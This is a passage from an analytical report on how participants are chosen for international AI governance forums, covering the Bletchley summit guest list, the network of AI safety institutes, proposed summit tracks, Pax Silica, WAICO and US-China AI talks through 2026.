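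The United Arab Emirates' standing in AI rose after GPAI was founded. A state-backed laboratory there released the Falcon language models in 2023, and the government took part in the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Velasco and colleagues include the Middle East among the regions whose leading AI companies made safety commitments. If organisers had revised their list to reflect recent capability, the Emirates would have had a stronger claim than Australia or Kenya, neither of which had a comparable developer. Yet Australia and Kenya joined and the Emirates did not, and inertia can explain only Australia's place.

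Most of the network's members would fail a strict test of this kind. Thigo argued at the Delhi summit that "the global north of artificial intelligence is two countries and a few companies", according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). He also pointed out that Kenya was the only Global South country in the network.

Capability could instead mean having a public body that can test advanced models, which seems a fairer standard for a network of safety institutes and explains its membership better. CSIS reports that the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Singapore had set up institutes, while Canada and South Korea had announced plans for them. France had a partnership between two public research bodies that could do similar work. Germany and Italy had no safety institute, which may help explain why they dropped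 out.

Australia and Kenya do not fit this explanation either, because CSIS found that neither had clearly said whether it would create an institute. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as safety institutes and "government mandated offices", a description broad enough to include both countries and probably Germany, whose federal cybersecurity agency already worked on AI.

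Governments had institutes partly because they had taken part in the earlier meetings. The United Kingdom and the United States announced theirs at Bletchley, and South Korea announced its own at Seoul. Governments in the leaders' group had discussed safety testing together and had a diplomatic reason to set up a body that could work with the others. By late 2024, they looked better qualified for a technical network than governments that had not joined those discussions. Increasing returns would work this way, with early participation producing the capability that later justifies membership.

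Several countries with strong AI research and close ties to the older groups did not join. Israel and Switzerland belong to the OECD and attended Bletchley. India helped found GPAI, took part in both early summits and hosted the Delhi summit. None of the three was in the leaders' group. Their failure to join suggests that belonging to the OECD or GPAI was of limited help without also being in the leaders' group. But India may not have wanted to join. One of its senior AI officials, Abhishek Singh, helped develop a separate network of research institutions from the Global South.

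The departure of Germany and Italy is evidence against the idea that membership carries over by inertia. Both belonged to every older group in the series and had signed the founding statement, yet within four months they were no longer on the list. So while a forum is still taking shape, old members can lose their places and a newcomer such as Kenya can gain one.

Since then, the network has changed its name, focus and coordinator, but its membership has stayed the same, and Kenya is still the only country to have joined from outside the leaders' group. In 2024, CSIS recommended opening the network to more countries, perhaps with a minimum level of expertise as a condition. The founding mission statement made inclusion one of four priorities, but defined it as sharing information and tools with other countries, and set out no procedure for joining. The members may have turned applicants down,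 or no country may have applied.

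## Which exclusions did organisers choose, and for what reasons?

British ministers and officials publicly discussed for months whom they would invite to the Bletchley summit, so outsiders can check their stated reasons against the countries they invited.

### Membership as a design decision

In *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) argue that states design institutions to solve particular problems, so the differences between institutions are not random. Membership is one of five features they try to explain, along with the range of issues, centralisation, rules for control and flexibility.

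They make three predictions about membership, other things being equal. First, a group should be smaller when its members have more to gain by breaking the agreement, because cheating is harder to deter in a large group and a small one can sometimes keep the benefits for those who cooperate. Second, a group should be more selective when governments are unsure what the others want, because a demanding entry condition helps show which of them mean to cooperate. The World Trade Organization, for example, makes applicants bring their domestic economic rules into line with its own, which a government is unlikely to do otherwise. Third, a group should be larger when the main dispute is over how to share the gains. With more members, each government worries less about falling behind one particular rival, and there are more ways to compensate the losers.

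For frontier AI, these predictions depend on what a meeting is about. A declaration that AI carries risks is very easy for a government to keep, so many can sign it. An agreement to test models before their release is harder to keep, because companies lose money while they wait to release a product, so it should attract a smaller group. A negotiation over access to the technology should involve a larger group, since it is mostly about who gets what.

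Koremenos and colleagues distinguish the members of an institution, who are chosen, from the "number" of actors involved in a problem. The number includes everyone whose behaviour affects others on the issue or who feels the effects. For frontier AI, that is nearly every country, although very few control the technology. But an earlier decision about membership can also determine who counts later. For example, only EU members take part when the EU discusses monetary union, even though outsiders feel the effects. The theory is therefore compatible with the path dependence Pierson describes, but Koremenos and colleagues consider conscious choice more important.

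The theory has two weaknesses as a guide to summits. It covers arrangements that several governments negotiate, but the host of an invitation summit chooses the guests alone. Some of its predictions also favour small groups while others favour large ones, so a scholar could find a rational purpose for almost any guest list afterwards.

### The guest list at Bletchley

Much of the exclusion at Bletchley followed from the format. The UK government limited the event to about 100 participants to keep the discussion small and focused, according to its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023). UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023) reports that Matt Clifford, one of the prime minister's two representatives for the summit, planned to divide the places roughly between cabinet ministers, heads of AI companies, academics and civil society. An even split would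 give ministers about 25 places, so the format ruled out most of the world's governments, whichever countries the organisers preferred.

The venue was also small. Viscount Camrose, who spoke for the government on AI policy, called this a "downside of Bletchley Park" but said it had imposed discipline on attendance, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit attendees*.

These limits were less strict than they sounded. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 120 organisations as confirmed attendees, not counting the hosts: 27 foreign governments, 7 multilateral organisations, 46 research and civil society bodies, and 40 companies and industry groups. Clifford had said that the only companies present would be those building the most powerful models, but the list includes Palantir, a data analytics company, and Trail of Bits, a security firm. The organisers could have invited more countries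 by inviting fewer companies.

The UK government never published a rule for choosing countries. In June 2023 it promised to bring together "key countries" (*UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*), and in September it repeated the phrase without defining it. Later that month, its introduction to the summit referred to a small number of countries that had "already done thinking in this area". In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) described the guests as "the countries most advanced in using it". These are different criteria, since a government may have thought hard about the dangers of AI while its economy uses little of it. A minister answering a question about the Chinese genomics company BGI told the UK Parliament that the government had also considered national security when choosing whom to invite.

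The organisers also excluded some subjects. The introduction concentrated on misuse and loss of control, and left misinformation, bias and mass automation to national governments and existing international processes. Its examples of such processes were the OECD, GPAI, the Council of Europe and the Hiroshima AI Process, all permanent groups with limited membership. The government was therefore referring many countries with these concerns to forums they had not joined.

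Membership of the older groups, the OECD, the G20 and GPAI, explains the attendance of countries in all three better than it explains the rest of the guest list at Bletchley. Eleven countries belonged to all three in 2023, and all but Mexico attended. Of the 28 countries at the summit, 22 belonged to at least one of the groups, but so did 27 countries that did not attend. The other six at the summit were Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates, which belonged to none of the groups and so would not have been selected from the membership lists alone.

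Ministers gave no reason for inviting only six of the EU's 27 members: France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. UKTN, citing the startup publication Sifted, reported that Britain had invited them by 7 September, the week formal talks with other governments began. The same six appear on the final list, so Britain seems to have added no other EU member in the following eight weeks. All six belonged to GPAI, but so did six other EU members, including Denmark, Poland and Sweden. Economic size fits the selection better, because five of the six were the EU's five largest economies. The exception, Ireland, is Britain's closest neighbour and hosts the European headquarters of several American technology companies. The EU had its own seat, which may have made it easier to pass over the other 21 members.

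Seven guests clearly belonged to the Global South: Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda. Sunak's test does not explain their presence well, as it is hard to argue that Rwanda was ahead of Sweden or Finland in using AI. The organisers probably also wanted regional balance. A week after the summit, Clifford told MPs of an early decision to make the first day "broad and inclusive", according to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023).

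Clifford did not tell the MPs why the organisers chose these seven. South Africa, a G20 member, was not on the final list, although UKTN had expected it to attend. The seven did more than add to the number of countries present. Clifford reported that participants had often asked where the Global South fitted in when only a few companies, in the United States, London and China, could build the largest models.

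### The argument over China

China was the one country whose invitation ministers defended at length. In June the prime minister's spokesman described the summit as a gathering of "like-minded countries", according to the Manila Bulletin. *Sunak in DC*, published by City A.M., reported that the spokesman also denied it was an alliance against China and Russia. By late September the plan had changed, and the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, told the Financial Times that meaningful multilateralism required engaging with China.

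The former prime minister Liz Truss urged Sunak to reconsider inviting China and to work with allies instead, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023). Sunak replied that a serious AI strategy had to include at least an attempt to engage all the leading AI powers. In a written answer to the UK Parliament, *China* (2023), the minister Paul Scully argued that the government could not protect the British public from the risks of AI if it excluded one of the leading AI nations.

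Experts outside government had another argument for inviting China. *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, a workshop account from the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that several participants saw the summit as a rare chance to include China, which was likely to be absent from G7 and OECD discussions. One participant opposed the invitation. Chatham House adds that Britain wanted to lead in AI governance, a motive ministers mentioned less often. A summit that included China would do more for that ambition than another meeting of allies.

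This was clearly a deliberate choice, judged by the signs set out earlier. Ministers stated a criterion, defended it against members of their own party and changed their original plan in order to apply it.

The British organisers also limited China's invitation. The Japan Times (2023) reported that Chinese vice-minister Wu Zhaohui attended a ministerial meeting on the second day, although Britain had not listed China among the "like-minded" participants and China did not appear in the official photograph. Britain declined to say why at the time.

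Clifford later told MPs that two meetings ran in parallel. The technology secretary chaired one for ministers from all 28 countries, about plans for a scientific report on AI. The prime minister chaired the other, on safety testing, for the ten countries of the leaders' group. According to Clifford, the organisers had always intended to hold a session for like-minded countries only. The statements from June support this, and suggest that the summit was originally planned for the like-minded group and the wider meeting was added later.

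Clifford said the organisers left China out of the second meeting for jurisdictional reasons. Chinese AI companies did not serve customers outside China and Western ones did not serve customers inside it, so the organisers saw no point in discussing intrusive tests of Western models with Chinese officials. They also wanted to meet with countries that shared values and had long cooperated on security.

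These reasons explain China's absence from the leaders' session but not the absence of the other 17 countries. American AI companies did business in Brazil, India and Kenya, and the Netherlands, Spain and Türkiye are members of NATO. Australia and Italy, which did take part, had no leading developer of their own. The most obvious difference is that seven of the ten participating countries made up the G7, and Clifford called the session a "G7-plus-plus track". Emran Mian, a senior official who gave evidence alongside Clifford, told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the same officials and ministers worked on the G7 process and set up the summit. His testimony is unusually direct evidence of how an existing group's membership can carry over into a new forum.

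The two sizes of meeting fit the first prediction of Koremenos and colleagues, because the smaller group dealt with testing, where companies had a commercial reason to cut corners. Their second prediction fits less well, because the organisers relied on existing alliances and did not require any government to prove its intentions by accepting a burdensome condition.

The organisers chose the companies for the second day in a similar way. Britain invited nine developers, seven of them from an American list of companies that had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Clifford said the organisers had added Mistral, a French company, to represent models that anyone can download and modify. The ninth was Elon Musk's company, and Clifford's only explanation for inviting it was a joke about Musk.

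The government has not published the list of invitations. Shortly before the summit, Byline Times (2023) tried without success to obtain the guest list from the technology department. In November a member of Parliament asked for the invitation and attendance lists, but the minister Saqib Bhatti referred only to the published list of organisations that attended (UK Parliament, *AI Safety Summit*, 2023). A further answer promised a more detailed list of attendees (UK Parliament, *AI Safety Summit*, 2024).

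Outsiders therefore cannot tell which absent countries Britain did not invite and which declined. The published list was also not final. New Zealand was among the confirmed governments on 31 October but did not sign the declaration the next day, and Chile, which was not on the list, signed it.

### A closed conference on safety frameworks

The same department gave more precise answers about another small event a year later. In September 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute announced an invitation-only conference in San Francisco on frontier AI safety frameworks, which are companies' plans for managing the risks of their most capable models. A member of the public asked under the Freedom of Information Act how the organisers were choosing the guests.

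The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote in its *Response* (2024) that the conference was mainly for staff of companies that had signed the safety commitments made at the Seoul summit, particularly those putting the commitments into practice. Researchers in related fields were a second group. The department withheld invitees' names as personal data. It expected guests to pay their own expenses, though it would consider helping individual researchers who could not otherwise attend.

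The requester replied that many researchers fit this description and asked how the organisers would choose among them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology answered that the criterion was past or current high-quality work on the topics in the call for submissions, and that it had also looked for people with hands-on experience. It disclosed a limit of 90 participants and named the researchers' institutions. Anyone else could email the organisers, who would apply the same criteria if places remained.

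The department described the 44 institutions as signatories of the commitments. This must be a slip, because the list consists largely of universities, think tanks and public agencies. Most are American or British, one is in Abu Dhabi, and none is in Africa, Latin America, or South or East Asia. All the government bodies are British, American or part of the EU. The network of safety institutes launched in the same city that week, but the list includes no government body from its seven other member countries.

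This does not show that the organisers set out to exclude anyone. Safety frameworks were a new and specialised subject, so requiring previous work would favour the few places where people already studied them. The cost of travel would have a similar effect. But the department did not disclose who judged the researchers' work, what counted as high quality, whether geography mattered or whom the organisers turned down.

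A technical conference is also a poor guide to how governments choose one another, but the quality of its explanation can usefully be compared with Bletchley's. The conference's criterion, obtained after two requests and 17 days, was more specific than anything ministers had published about the choice of countries for the summit.

### A proposed core group for future summits

Before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues compared four ways of selecting participants.

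| Model | How it works | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host-driven selection | The host decides, perhaps after consulting the previous and next hosts | Flexible and quick | The guests may change each time, and the host may appear to favour its friends |
| Curated membership | Countries belong if they meet agreed criteria | Continuity, and a clear path for newcomers | A few powerful countries may dominate, and fair criteria are hard to agree |
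| Blended model | Permanent members meet with guests whom the host picks | Continuity with some flexibility | Members and guests may come into conflict |
| Universal participation | Every country may attend | Broad legitimacy | Decisions are difficult and results may be weak |

One recommendation is to combine curated membership with the blended model in two tracks. Track 1 would be for negotiations on the governance of advanced AI, possibly with the leading AI companies as observers. In Track 2, a broader set of countries would discuss how AI can serve the public interest and how it affects society.

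The 16 suggested members of Track 1 are Australia, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. None is in Africa or Latin America. The list includes all ten countries from the leaders' session at Bletchley, plus China, India, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Arab Emirates.

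Velasco and colleagues list national AI capabilities, authority over leading developers, expert talent and regulation as the criteria for Track 1. They set no thresholds and do not show how any country performs, so a reader could not work out from the criteria why Spain is on the list and Israel is not. They also mention geographical diversity in their general discussion of how to identify leading AI countries, but they do not include it in the criteria for Track 1, where it might have helped an African or Latin American country.

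The memo's main reason for a small core is that it could reach agreements more easily than a large forum. Its second reason is that countries with fewer resources already take part in global institutions that deal with AI more broadly, and the summits should not duplicate this work. This second reason is weak, because the memo also justifies the summits on the grounds that no other forum focuses on the most capable systems. If only Track 1 discusses those systems, taking part in a general forum is a poor substitute for taking part in Track 1.

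Track 2 would also be only partly independent. The host would set its agenda, but a steering committee of Track 1 members could propose which countries to invite. Velasco and colleagues also advise concentrating any political declarations in Track 1.

Duncan Snidal co-wrote both the memo and the theory of rational design, and the proposal follows the theory in reserving the most demanding agreements for a small group. It fits less well with Koremenos and colleagues' argument for linking issues, in which governments win over countries that an agreement would leave worse off by offering them something on another subject. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for instance, offered peaceful nuclear technology to states that agreed to forgo nuclear weapons. A similar bargain on AI might offer better access to the technology in return for support for safety rules. It would be harder to strike if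 safety and public benefit were on separate tracks with different members.

Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that their plan could damage the summits' legitimacy, by which they mean broad recognition of a forum as fair, representative and entitled to make decisions. They accept that a selective group may look elitist and that deciding which countries count as leaders in AI is not straightforward. They call for periodic reviews of the criteria and for ways to bring in the Global South, but do not specify how a country outside Track 1 could influence its decisions. Not all 30 authors endorse every recommendation.

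### Which cases were inherited and which were chosen?

The table applies the signs of inertia and design to these cases, and to the related ones from earlier sections.

| Case | Signs of inheritance | Signs of choice | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPAI's growth from 28 to 46 countries | 16 of the 18 additional countries came from the OECD | The two bodies decided to join forces | Mostly inherited |
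| China's invitation to Bletchley | None, since the original plan was for like-minded countries | Ministers gave reasons and defended them | Chosen |
| Other countries on the first day at Bletchley | Ten of the 11 countries in the OECD, the G20 and GPAI attended | Six guests belonged to none of these groups | Mixed |
| Leaders' session at Bletchley | Seven of the ten countries were the G7, and the same officials worked on both | Clifford explained why China was absent | Mixed |
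| Seoul ministerial statement | 25 of the 27 countries had been at Bletchley | The organisers widened the theme | Mostly inherited |
| Network of safety institutes | Eight of the nine countries came from the leaders' group | The United States brought in Kenya | Mixed |
| Paris summit | The series already existed | A new host widened both the programme and the guest list | Chosen |
| San Francisco conference | Previous work in the field was an advantage | The department disclosed its criteria | Chosen |
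| Proposed Track 1 | It keeps all ten countries from the leaders' session | Velasco and colleagues state criteria and add five countries | Mixed |

"Mixed" covers two different situations. On the first day at Bletchley, most of the guests came from old memberships and the organisers added others. For the leaders' session, the organisers deliberately left China out of the group of ten, but the group otherwise looks largely inherited. The reasons Clifford gave do not explain why Brazil or Spain had no place.

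The choice of participants for one forum can also carry over to later ones. Most members of the network of safety institutes, for example, came from the leaders' group at Bletchley. Mian seems to have expected something similar, telling MPs that Britain had "set a lot of the tram lines" by hosting the first summit.

The judgement on Seoul is tentative, because the organisers may have reviewed the Bletchley list before reusing it. For individual countries, the evidence is often too thin for any judgement. Mexico belonged to all three older groups and later signed the Seoul statement, so inertia doesn't explain its absence from Bletchley, and nobody has given a reason for it. South Africa and Sweden raise the same problem. Each of the three may have declined an invitation, lost its place to another country or never come up in discussion. The invitation letters and early drafts of the guest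 list could settle the matter. If an official crossed out a country's name, its exclusion was a choice, but if the name appears in no draft, probably nobody considered it.

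## How does rivalry between the United States and China decide who is invited?

In 2023 British politicians argued over whether to invite China to a summit on AI. Christina Davis, a political scientist at Harvard, has studied similar choices across decades of international organisations. In her book *Discriminatory Clubs* (2023), she argues that governments usually admit their friends and keep out their rivals. Her main result, summarised in *Who Joins the Club?* (Davis, 2025), is that the best predictor of membership is geopolitical alignment, meaning that a country is allied with the existing members or votes as they do at the UN. A country's economic policies and the quality of its government matter less.

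### The evidence on alignment

Davis and Pratt (2020), in *The forces of attraction*, examined 231 organisations that dealt with economic cooperation between 1949 and 2014. They left out universal bodies, which any state may join, and did not count a state as a potential member of another region's organisation. In the remaining cases, existing members had some say over who joined. Alignment predicted membership both at an organisation's founding and as it grew, even after they accounted for trade between the countries.

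They then used a finite mixture model to estimate the share of membership decisions that fits each motive. The model assumes that some decisions follow alignment and others follow trade. Alignment accounted for an estimated 44 per cent of decisions.

Davis and Pratt offer two reasons for this favouritism. Economic gains can pay for military strength, so governments prefer to share them with allies. Members can also offer entry in exchange for a country's support on security. Turkey, for example, joined the OECD in 1961 although it could add little to economic coordination. Davis argues that founders often keep entry rules vague so that they can treat friends and rivals differently. GPAI's requirement that members have an active record on responsible AI is also open to interpretation.

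The link between alignment and membership is well established, but its cause is less certain. Stone (2023), reviewing Christina L. Davis's *Discriminatory Clubs*, points out that allies also tend to share values and economic systems, so security may not be the reason they admit each other. For most organisations, and for AI forums too, the data also show who joined but not who applied, so it is unclear whether the members refused an absent rival or it never asked to join.

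Carnegie (2024), in *The Role of Rivals in International Organizations*, asks why leading states do not admit their rivals first, since membership might restrain them. She suggests that the motive to restrain rivals may be stronger in security bodies, such as arms control arrangements, than in the economic organisations that Davis mainly studied. Frontier AI is both an economic prize and a security risk, so we might expect the United States and China to form separate groups on chips and market access but to talk to each other about accidents and weapons, which is broadly what they did in 2026.

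### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a US State Department initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to semiconductors and data centres. Seven countries founded it in Washington on 12 December 2025: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Australia's Department of Industry published their non-binding agreement in full as *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). The signatories agreed to reduce excessive dependence on unreliable suppliers, cooperate on screening investments and try to give "trusted partners" access to the full range of AI technology. They did not define a trusted partner or set out a procedure for joining, the kind of vagueness Davis describes.

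The organisers of Pax Silica considered using older groups and decided against it. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who helped design Pax Silica, told the Financial Times that no existing grouping was "purpose-built to manage the AI economy", according to Brussels Report (2026). He also presented it as an alternative to initiatives such as the UN's Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to the Global Dialogue. By the signs set out earlier, this is deliberate design. Yet six of the seven founders already belonged to the network of safety institutes and had been in the leaders' group at Bletchley. Israel was the only founder from outside both groups.

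In *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps*, the Washington think tank ORF America called the first selection of partners "a bit haphazard", because Canada, Taiwan and the EU were only guests and India was missing. India joined in early 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that some commentators saw the group as a club whose insiders could control access to semiconductors.

The second summit took place in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists ten new members: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Panama and the EU. They brought the total to 24 signatories (23 countries and the EU). Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) gives a total of 25 by August.

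At the same summit, the United States and 34 others signed a broader text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. They supported wider access to computing power, joint exports of AI technology and regulation that favours growth. Signing did not make a country a member of Pax Silica. Bahrain, for instance, signed without having joined, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026).

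### How far alignment explains the members

The founders, the June group, Finland, India, Norway, the Philippines, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates account for 22 of the 23 member countries. Without the United States, 21 of these remain. Ten are its treaty allies in NATO, Asia or the Pacific, and five more, all in Latin America, are parties with it to the Rio Treaty, a 1947 defence pact. These 15 countries make up 71 per cent of the 21, whereas only about a quarter of all other UN members have such a treaty with the United States.

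Political ties also came up in the diplomacy around the summit. When a reporter asked about the Emirates, Helberg spoke of reaffirming the relationship and praised the country's "courage" during a difficult period, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). A Japanese government account, *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026), describes the initiative as cooperation among "like-minded countries", the phrase British officials had used for the smaller meeting at Bletchley.

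But alignment does not explain the whole list, which includes Kazakhstan, a member of a military alliance led by Russia, and India, which has long avoided formal alliances. Usefulness to the supply chain explains some cases better. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Argentina, Chile and Kazakhstan have minerals, and Panama has the canal. The State Department plans to test a system for tracking shipments of chips and minerals in Panama's ports. Neither explanation accounts for the absence of Canada, a NATO ally with large mineral reserves. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean reports criticism that the group left out both Canada and Mexico.

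Pax Silica also reached countries that the older forums had missed. El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Panama and Qatar were among the 118 countries that the UN advisory body counted as absent. Competition with China can therefore widen participation to countries that have something one side needs.

In November 2026, ten members of Pax Silica adopted the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to stop the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, lists them as the seven founders of Pax Silica plus India, Qatar and the Emirates. None of the countries that joined Pax Silica in June is on the list. Stone cites Davis's argument that clubs tend to admit too many members, and that some members then want a narrower club. Pax Silica may already have reached that stage, although others could still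 sign the declaration.

Membership has brought few concrete benefits so far. Bean finds few tangible results beyond the joint statement, and participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues questioned what the initiative had to offer. According to the same summary, many signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models, because the US government had held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model.

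### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at that year's summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). WAICO will have its headquarters in China.

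Xi presented China as a partner for developing countries. Capelouto (2026) reports in *Token diplomacy* that Xi promoted open-source AI in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai and warned against a "solo performance by a single country". Xi also pledged to help align rules and technical standards through WAICO. Earlier that month in Geneva, Chinese officials and executives had explained to ministers from Pakistan, Russia, Zambia and elsewhere how open-source AI could help their economies.

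The response was more limited than this offer suggests. Participants quoted anonymously by Tanner and colleagues said the signatories were mostly large emerging economies, with few from Africa and none from the West. They saw the launch more as public relations than as a set of clear commitments.

Capelouto's interviews suggest one reason for caution in Africa, although they do not show which governments signed. Chinese companies built Tanzania's national fibre network with Chinese state loans, but Nkundwe Mwasaga, head of the country's information technology commission, thought American AI was ahead. He is developing a national system that will let local startups use American or Chinese models. Cameroon is testing a small model for civil servants on an IBM computer. Capelouto found that many officials were wary of Chinese models because the developers had not disclosed their training data.

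Davis's account fits WAICO only partly. Carnegie discusses research finding that China used the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, a development bank it founded, to reach countries with which it had weaker ties. If China took the same approach with WAICO, it would have welcomed Western members, and their absence would reflect their own choice. The same list of members could also result from China inviting only friendly governments, and we can't tell from the number of signatories which happened.

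### Comparing the two groups

| Agreement | Led by | Signatories | Who they are | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | United States | 23 countries and the EU | Mostly high-income, in Europe, Asia, the Gulf and the Americas | Supply chains, investment and access for trusted partners |
| AI Opportunity Partnership statement | United States | 35 | Pax Silica members and other partners, such as Bahrain | Light regulation, exports and computing power |
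| San Francisco Declaration | United States | 10 countries | All high-income except India | Protecting AI technology from transfer or misuse |
| WAICO agreement | China | 29 countries | Mainly large emerging economies, few in Africa and none in the West | Open models, help for developing countries, and shared rules |

Of the 22 Pax Silica countries named above, 17 are high-income under the World Bank's 2025 classification. The other five (Argentina, El Salvador, India, Kazakhstan and the Philippines) are middle-income. None of the 22 is in Africa, so both groups have little or no membership on the continent with the most countries missing from the older forums.

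Capelouto reports how many signatories WAICO has, as do Tanner and colleagues, but neither source names them, so Western countries are the only ones we can rule out as members of both WAICO and Pax Silica. It would not be unusual for a country to belong to both. Australia, India, South Korea and the United Kingdom all joined the China-led Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, although the United States and Japan stayed out. Singapore helped found Pax Silica, yet Capelouto lists it among the places that seem less worried about building on Chinese models.

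Neither Pax Silica nor WAICO is mainly concerned with the safety of frontier systems. The Pax Silica Declaration lists "frontier foundation models" alongside other supply-chain items such as minerals and energy, and its signatories did not commit to testing models for dangerous abilities or reporting accidents. Xi argued for WAICO mostly on the grounds of access and development, though the organization's work on shared rules could later extend to safety. Joining either group does not give a country a place in the network of safety institutes, and the 163 countries missing from the frontier forums are no closer to taking part in them.

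Older groups can still bring the two rivals together. On 2 September 2026, innovation ministers from the G20, including China's, agreed a statement on emerging technologies, the Washington Examiner reports. China has belonged to the G20 since 1999, long before the current competition over AI. Inherited membership usually keeps countries out, but here it is why China took part. The ministers again dealt mainly with economic subjects: innovation policy, skills, intellectual property, standards and supply chains.

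### Company heads at the Évian summit

France hosted the G7 summit at Évian-les-Bains from 15 to 17 June 2026 and invited five partner countries: Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea. It also invited executives from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Salesforce, and several startups. According to Tanner and colleagues, the heads of government discussed regulation, networks and AI infrastructure with technology executives over a working lunch. China was neither a member nor a partner, and none of the six named companies is Chinese.

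Twelve countries took part, counting the G7 members and the partners. The other 181 UN members had no representative of their own, though some EU countries could rely on the EU's seat. The companies could discuss regulation with seven heads of government, an opportunity that most countries where people use their products did not have.

Leaders who want to regulate frontier AI systems have good reason to invite and question the companies that build them, because the companies know things about these systems that governments do not. But the companies also have a financial interest in the rules, and a government that imports AI may have different concerns about price, language or liability. Nobody at the lunch was responsible for raising those concerns for the absent countries, although the partner governments could have done so at other points in the summit.

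The companies still had a smaller role than a government. The partners took part throughout the discussions, and the G7 leaders themselves adopted the summit's nine declarations, including one calling for a safer digital space for children. The leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, although the G7's digital ministers had met in May as officials updated the process's reporting framework for companies. The executives had access to the leaders, but outsiders cannot tell whether they changed any decision.

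Companies can also try to set the agenda without a seat at an international forum. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-based, industry-funded standards body that would check frontier models before they reached the American market. Emrys Schoemaker, who directs a digital governance programme in Geneva, describes it as a private regulator answerable to Washington. Its standards would affect other countries that use the same models, but those countries would have no vote on them.

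Some Global South leaders gained regular access to AI executives that summer, but on another subject. In July the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, launched a commission whose roughly 44 members include the leaders of Namibia, Nigeria, Rwanda and Togo and executives from Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia. Its first priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline, according to Tanner and colleagues.

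### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, their presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The talks stalled after Donald Trump returned to office in 2025. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) says the two governments agreed to restart them during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, wanted a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorist or criminal groups.

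Officials held the first new session in September as part of their regular trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). This put AI safety alongside tariffs and market access, so either side could use progress on one issue as leverage on the others. Davis and Pratt describe similar bargaining, although here the parties are rivals.

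Later that month, during Xi's state visit to the United States, the two governments agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents and to hold another round of talks in November (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). It is unclear whether those talks took place. The White House said the leaders had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

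When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)), though Washington had tightened its restrictions on AI chip exports to China just beforehand. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This goes further than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but neither side has explained how it will work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)).

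Six months of diplomacy had therefore restarted the talks and produced an agreement to create an incident channel, but no published rules. In Shenzhen, the two presidents also disagreed about what should come next, as the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) shows.

### The case for a two-country channel, and the worries of others

Talks between only the United States and China exclude the other 191 UN members, but these two countries have most of the capacity to build frontier AI systems. Tanner and colleagues cite an estimate by the UN's scientific panel that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. An agreement between them would therefore cover around 90 per cent of that computing power. If they don't agree, any wider agreement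 would leave out at least one of the two governments whose cooperation matters most.

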